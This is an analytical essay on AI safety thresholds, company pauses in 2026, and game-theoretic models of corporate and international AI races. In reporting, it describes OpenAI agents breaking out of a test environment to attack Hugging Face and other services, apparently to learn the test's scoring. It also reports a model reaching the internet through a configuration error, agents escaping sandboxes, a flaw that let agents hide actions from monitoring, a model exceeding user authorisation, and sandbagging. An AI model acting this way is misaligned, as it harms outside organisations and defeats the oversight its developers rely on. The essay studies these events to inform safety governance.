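Astra's threshold changed development, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the July attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In its August announcement, the company gave both the attack and Astra's early test results as reasons for slowing down. In its September account, it linked the two-week pause only to the attack.

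OpenAI's later decisions, to pause training in September after an agent escaped from a training environment and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, had even less to do with a threshold. OpenAI made its clearest decisions to stop in response to how its models had behaved, whereas a capability threshold is based on what a model can do.

The thresholds for AI self-improvement would do little to slow its early stages. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra reached this level in November 2026, but the only specific safeguard the 2025 framework requires at this level is tighter security around the model.

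OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator and gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace. After three months at that pace, the company would already have built about three new generations, and the decision point would have passed.

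### When the tests run out

A threshold is useful only while somebody can measure whether a model has reached it. One of the best-known measures of how well AI systems work independently is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says METR first built the measure from three sets of tasks, ranging from work that takes a programmer a few seconds to problems that can take an expert eight hours.

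In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Horizon estimates become unreliable when a model solves most of the longest tasks in a test. Suppose those tasks take ten hours and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A model that solves eight out of ten has odds of 4 to 1, so its horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, is 4 × 10 = 40 hours. If it solves nine, the odds are 9 to 1 and the horizon is 90 hours, so one extra success more than doubles the estimate. If it solves all ten, the test can't measure its horizon.

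Testers could add longer tasks, but having skilled people do 100 tasks that each take a month would require more than eight person-years of work. By the time the results came in, the newest models might have passed that level too. A rule could clearly set a threshold at a horizon of 100 hours, but nobody could currently tell whether a model had reached it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as a problem still under study. A company can guard against this by assuming the highest ability consistent with the evidence. But if the evidence is consistent with almost any level of ability, the company must either apply the strictest safeguards to everything or rely on its own judgement.

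### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

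They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 10% and 5% to the actual tokens in a short text. The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00, which average about 2.0, so the perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens. A better model with an average loss of 1.8 would have a perplexity of about 6.0.

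Jakub Pachocki had made the technical case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he published the company's figures from a test on its internal code.

| Model or range | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began producing important mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

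The remaining drop from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki does not know what new abilities it will bring, and he notes that nobody predicted the earlier ones from the loss. This is why he would limit perplexity itself. A test for hacking detects only hacking, whereas a perplexity limit could apply before anyone knew which dangerous ability to test for.

Developers can also estimate a model's loss before they train it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. A limit on loss could therefore apply in the week before pretraining starts, when changing the plan costs little, whereas a test of a finished model comes after the company has paid to train it.

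### Why the figures are hard to compare

Software code is easier to predict than a novel, so the same model has a different perplexity on each. Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 2,000. One company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its model's average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. The other company splits it into 1,250 tokens, so its model's average loss is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5.0. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well.

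Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible, using the same tokenizer as OpenAI and, with permission, OpenAI's test text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reporting a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base. Suleyman suggests that other companies measure loss per byte instead of per token, which would remove the difference in the example above. They would still need a shared text that none of them had used in training.

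A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that learning to reason in a chain of thought makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. In thezvi's reading of the published graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. If a perplexity limit had been set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023, the industry could have developed reasoning models and agents without reaching it.

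Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some text is unpredictable. A fall in loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. So regulators would find it hard to space a series of limits evenly. These weaknesses are good reasons to use perplexity only alongside other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

To pass the first threshold, a model would have to be monitorable, and OpenAI has found that monitorability declines as models improve. Most capability thresholds treat two equally capable models alike, even if people can follow the reasoning of only one. OpenAI's rule could influence which path companies take, because a more readable design could let a developer move on sooner, giving it a commercial reason to choose that design.

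The proposal is still far from a working rule. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, 2026).

### Rules written by the companies they bind

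OpenAI chose its thresholds, designed the tests and judged the results. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The chief executive can decide without the group, and changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same people. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American policy institute, objects that "Critical" is OpenAI's own threshold on its own scale, and wants a public register of which systems have crossed important thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the first version, thezvi thought the Critical thresholds were too high and warned that the framework depended on the company following its spirit and not gaming the measurements.

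One reply is that developers have the models, the staff and the most detailed knowledge of what their systems can do, so outsiders would struggle to write useful tests without their help. A published commitment also gives critics something to check. OpenAI promised in writing to halt development, so anyone can compare that promise with its conduct in August 2026.

The companies have also reported results that caused them trouble. OpenAI could have kept quiet about Astra in August and avoided weeks of questions, and even the Dukakis Institute says that OpenAI disclosed unusually well. But customers also learn from a Critical rating that a model is powerful, so announcing one is weaker evidence of honesty than it first appears. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up a profitable release because of its own threshold, and none of the cases above is a clear example.

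Outside checks would address more of the objection. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, although its framework requires outside evaluation only when OpenAI considers it necessary and feasible. Some triggers are already beyond a company's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and those duties depend partly on how much computing power a developer uses in training. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring independent testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*.

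A developer could fix part of the problem without waiting for a law. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt at the Critical level for biology and self-improvement but sets no standard for resuming, the same gap it had for cybersecurity. If the company published those standards, with pass marks, before it had a model that might need them, it could not tailor them to a product that was ready to sell.

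## How commercial competition affects the choice

A company that sets strict standards for its own models must decide whether to keep those standards when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision as a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions and the fastest team wins.

### A race between two teams

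Each team has an ability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

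A team that drops all precautions gains one point. This matters a lot if the teams' abilities range over 1.5 points and much less if they range over ten.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, µ is 1.5 and e is 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.75, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 0.75, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

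If both teams agreed on full safety, each could expect 0.5, compared with 0.375 in the race. But either team could raise its own result to about 0.508 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.9.

When n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety.

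Information about ability makes the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 3:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own ability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's ability | 30% | 54% |

When everyone's ability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. If it is 0.4 points ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. One exception to these patterns is that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. The winner is then likely to be a very able team that doesn't need to take risks.

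Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring some technological paths over others by directing research towards approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

### Where the model fits AI companies badly

The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies sell one system after another and often overtake each other. The companies also see their systems misbehave before any catastrophe, while a team in the model finds out whether it was careful enough only when the race ends.

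In the model, precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objects that a system needs some safety to be effective in the real world. If so, some precautions help a company compete, and the model exaggerates the danger. But the model also assumes that a team suffers the full harm of a disaster, whereas much of the harm from a company's AI would fall on other people.

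Finally, some AI companies own parts of their rivals, which lowers the enmity between them (e) because a company loses less when a rival it partly owns wins. At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November 2026, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

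### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2025, members of its safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Dario Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less capable than the team had feared. He called the decision painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report.

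A year later, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is similar to how the leading team behaves in the model, where it is careful only to the extent that it is ahead.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends this approach with rough figures. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone. This argument holds only if finishing first prevents the harm a less careful rival would do later. The new policy also allows Anthropic to continue without adequate safeguards when the race is closest, which is when the model predicts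 the most danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in a closed environment broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

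Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The same day, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an earlier and smaller pause. OpenAI had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the usual tests had missed.

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that let them execute code. It then began its two-week pause in reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research."

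Some of that burden continued after training restarted. OpenAI's new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted the largest run.

### OpenAI's second pause and its withheld model

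On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost."

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting configuration mistakes and unknown flaws in open-source software. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access before resuming training. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had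 found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In late September it shelved the model, which did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI gave up more by shelving the model than a developer does by pausing training, because it had already paid to build the product.

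### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays."

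Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the November delay. But Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The delay may not be a response to either problem, but it followed a summer of incidents across the industry.

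Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real sacrifice, because many of the transferred staff had been working on making Claude more capable.

### What rivals did during the pauses

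When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siegler compared that month to a caution flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but added that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

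Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the day the pause ended and replaced it with Gemini 4 Neon in November. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google reports in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model ranks third on an independent index of AI capability, just behind larger and slower models.

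These releases don't show that anyone exploited a pause. Developers need months to train and test a model, so Anthropic and Google had almost certainly prepared theirs before OpenAI paused. For the same reason, pauses of one or two weeks are weak evidence of what rivals would do if a leading company paused for a year.

### Investors and customers

Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November makes it possible to look for investors' reaction to Amodei's calls for slower development, which he had been making since September. The company still sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan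 Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Eleven days later, when he announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, adding roughly $190 billion to Anthropic's value. One day's trading can't show that investors liked the delay, since they may have been reacting to something else or welcoming a pause in spending. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes growing worry that AI companies will never earn back what they spend on infrastructure. Because the announcement came after the listing, it is also unclear what buyers would have paid if they had known about the delay.

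There is little sign that warnings about AI drove customers away. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the previous three months. But those figures predate the pretraining delay, which would affect sales only once customers had to wait for the next model.

Anthropic's shareholders can't vote to end the delay. According to The Tech Portal, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors can still sell their shares, and if that lowers the price, it would be more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to reward staff with shares.

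The company's bills create stronger pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its July to September rate. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, or about $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use the computing power to serve customers while it delays pretraining, so the delay doesn't waste all that money. But with such large commitments, it needs revenue to grow quickly, and new models are its main way to increase revenue.

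### The legal risk of slowing down together

A pause could put a company at less of a competitive disadvantage if its rivals agreed to pause too. In *Our principles*, OpenAI anticipates periods of working with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. However, competition law limits what rivals may agree to. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, and a joint promise to release no new models for six months could look like one.

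Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978, the United States Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. In Europe, regulators fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, but it shows that a pact to limit technical progress can be illegal even if it doesn't fix prices.

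Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards that leave companies free to compete in other ways, so a common test for monitorability would be legally safer than a common release date. Companies can also ask competition authorities for their view before signing an agreement, or lobby together for a law that would bind all of them.

Amodei prefers a law that includes compulsory waiting periods. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds relies on agreement between the companies and gives governments no specific role, as Diario TI points out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. This leaves more of the legal risk with the companies. Siegler mentions the suspicion that leading companies want to keep others from catching up, and standards that only the richest developers can afford would support it.

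OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the race may become more dangerous if rivals learn how capable each other's systems are, which is a reason to be careful about sharing measures of ability such as OpenAI's perplexity figures. Evidence that a rival is keeping to its safeguards should make the race less dangerous, because it removes one reason to neglect safety.

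### How much restraint competition allows

Competition evidently leaves AI companies some room to hold back. In 2023, no leading developer acted on the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the record of 2026 is more encouraging. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice and withheld a finished model, yet it was still among the leading developers in November. Anthropic then delayed its next model, although it said nothing had just gone wrong.

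Competition has so far left companies room to delay by only weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and both followed security failures. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but gaining one year would take nearly nine six-week delays. If a company is three months ahead, one such delay uses up about half its lead, and no company has yet shown that it would give up the rest.

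Safety may not have been the only motive. Siegler mentions cynical explanations for the August slowdown, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to cut spending before selling shares to the public. If these played a part, companies may be less willing to pause once they have more chips and money.

The pauses also did little to change the path, since OpenAI went back to training the same kind of agents. One of Anthropic's new practices comes closer to steering. According to Mathur, before the company uses a major change to its algorithms in training, it now assesses whether the change would make models harder to monitor. It can then reject such a change while doing so still takes little work.

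Competition can also reward caution. Business customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its authority, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected OpenAI's reputation with them. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of those organisations could stop buying from it or sue. Competition therefore gives AI developers a reason to prevent failures that buyers notice, but much less reason to reject a cheaper design that is harder to monitor and has not yet caused a visible accident.

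## How competition between states affects the choice

A government can order every company on its territory to slow down, but no one can order both the United States and China to do so, so any limit they accept has to be one that each would rather keep than break. States also have more to lose than companies by falling behind, since they may fear that a rival with AGI could disable their weapons. And states are better at hiding what they build. The Soviet Union, for example, developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps left out.

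### A fight over the steering wheel

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) compares the countries and companies competing for AGI to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the wheel. The competition could cause a disaster before anyone has built AGI, for instance if one state attacks another because it believes the other is about to build it.

In Young's model, each developer repeatedly decides how much computing power to commit and whether to share its results. Sharing adds to a common stock of knowledge that benefits everyone, but each developer is less secure the further its rivals advance. Let C be the benefit from a round of cooperation, D the benefit from cheating for a round, and P what a cheat gets in each later round, when the others punish it. Cooperation can last if

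δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P),

where δ is the value of a benefit next round compared with the same benefit now. If C is 6, D is 10 and P is 2, δ must be at least 0.5. With a weaker punishment that leaves the cheat with 5, it must be at least 0.8.

This reasoning assumes there will be later rounds. If the first state to build AGI could prevent the others from punishing it, a state close to success would have little reason to keep cooperating. Young's proof also assumes that everyone can see who cheats, although audits in the model catch only 80% of the cheaters they examine. If inspectors audited a quarter of the developers each round, a cheater would have a 20% chance of being caught each round and about an even chance of going undetected for three rounds (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

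Young suggests a consortium whose members register their training plans in advance and share model parameters with each other. That would require far more trust than the two leading countries have in each other. In 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

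### When a race becomes more dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams to two states developing a dangerous military technology. In the earlier model the team with the higher score always won. Here luck also matters. If k is a state's ability minus its level of safety, the first state wins with probability

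e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. Suppose two equally able states both choose full safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One then cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.8, which gives its technology a 20% chance of causing a disaster. At m = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55%, and its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 44%. At m = 10, its chance of winning rises to 88%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to 70%. A state that hates losing as much as it hates a disaster would therefore cut safety at m = 10 but not at m = 1.

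Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work. Physicists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission around 1940, but secrecy and spending grew once a bomb looked achievable. If AGI follows this pattern, states will find it easiest to hold back before they know how close they are to building it.

Their model also limits Armstrong and colleagues' warning about sharing information. When states learn each other's abilities, they may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and take more risks. In one example, public information makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

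A false belief about a rival can be dangerous too. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the researchers could choose cases that fit it.

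There is some experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, had participants choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk, and found that falling behind drove unsafe development. However, individuals in an experiment have much less at stake than governments, and they don't have to consult ministries or generals.

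### When safer technology leads to more risk

A state might try to make the race safer by giving its rival better safety techniques, but the rival may respond by taking more risk, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a state accepts a 10% chance of disaster and can finish its system in three years at that risk. A new technique then halves the risk at any given speed. The state could still take three years and face a 5% risk, or it could cut its testing, finish in two years and face a 10% risk again. With a rival close behind, it may prefer to finish sooner.

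Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough when developers trade the extra safety for speed. It adds that a breakthrough could even increase total risk in the model, though this is highly unlikely in practice. Safety research is most reliably useful to developers who are already going as fast as they can, because they cannot make that trade. A technique might therefore do more good if a reckless rival uses it than if a moderately careful one does.

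*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when a country that is behind a rival will use a risky technology. According to the paper's public summary, if the countries are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, it does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it gambles on the technology to get ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if the country behind catches up. A larger lead is therefore not always safer, and a policy that keeps a hostile rival just behind could produce the most dangerous gap.

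### How much time a lead buys

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Both figures are based on benchmark scores of released models and predate the models of late 2026. They exclude unreleased systems, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

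Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its nominal lead. In the main example, a follower is six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries, a process Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

A cautious leader could spend that time on safety research. Gan's scenario starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Normally 5% of the leader's computing power goes to safety and 50% to making models more capable. Applying his formulas to a wait at the start gives these chances of catastrophe:

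| Computing power for safety during the wait | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, the normal share | 56% | 39% |
| 20% | 47% | 25% |
| 55%, including everything freed from capability research | 37% | 14% |

The table leaves out the danger from existing models and the chips the leader would gain during the wait. The 75% starting risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If it were 25%, twelve months at the normal share would reduce it to about 10%. In either case, the risk differs greatly between six and twelve months, and between merely waiting and moving computing power to safety work.

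However, the leader's caution does not remove the follower's risk. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk and a waiting period much like those Amodei has proposed both lower the leader's risk but can raise the world's when the follower keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader late in the process, when catching up gives the follower very capable systems. Spreading the delay more evenly over the whole period avoids some of this.

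### Chip controls and their critics

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Gan's example, a follower with less computing power than the leader would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that halted, while a follower with equal computing power would take 4.4 months. A shortage of chips among followers therefore gives a cautious leader more than seven extra months. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave some support to this view in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

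But chip controls don't directly affect the 81% of progress that comes from diffusion. To reduce diffusion, American companies would have to protect their models and research methods from theft, and publish less. Publishing less would also keep useful safety research from Chinese developers.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called US chip export controls a failure in 2025 because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia wanted to sell to those companies, but his point also matters for safety, because inspectors can count chips much more easily when only a few factories make them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated.

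Companies can also use chips abroad remotely, without buying them. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month. The controls may therefore give a cautious leader more time while making it harder to negotiate an agreement that would use that time.

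The value of the time depends on how the leader uses it. If American companies use their whole lead to build more capable models, the controls preserve that lead without making AGI any safer.

### A single project or mutual threats

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work elsewhere, support the project jointly and share the benefits. If it worked, it would be the most direct way to steer AGI, because a single project could choose a readable or non-agentic design without the risk that a rival would overtake it.

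A single project's mistakes would also affect everyone, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Its member countries would have to stop their own companies, some of them now worth trillions of dollars, from developing AGI separately, and prevent other countries from starting their own projects.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, and that this threat can deter states from trying. A rival could start by spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and finally attack the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

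Threatening to attack whoever gets too far ahead is attractive because neither side has to trust the other. But progress towards AGI, unlike a nuclear explosion, is gradual and often secret, so a state would have to guess when its rival had gone too far. A wrong guess could start the war that Young fears. Sabotage also becomes less reliable if progress comes from better software running on many ordinary data centres. And the threat gives nobody a reason to prefer a safer design.

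### A pause with inspectors

Gan examines a third proposal, Plan A from the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development at the level of the best human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

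An agreement between two countries to pause AI training can weaken even if nobody breaks it. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed training would catch up with the most advanced AI, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. To keep cheating unattractive, the countries have to pay for more and more monitoring. In the example, this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them after almost 19 months.

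Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts about 25 months at the original monitoring cost. None of these changes alone comes near Plan A's five years. The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, especially about how much each government values its own lead, but any long pause would have to solve this problem, which a limit on new chips would address directly.

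### What inspectors could and could not check

Large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁷ calculations, the cap Aguirre proposes, would need about 290,000 chips running for 100 days and draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a large town. Satellites could see the buildings, and inspectors could compare the electricity use with the declared work.

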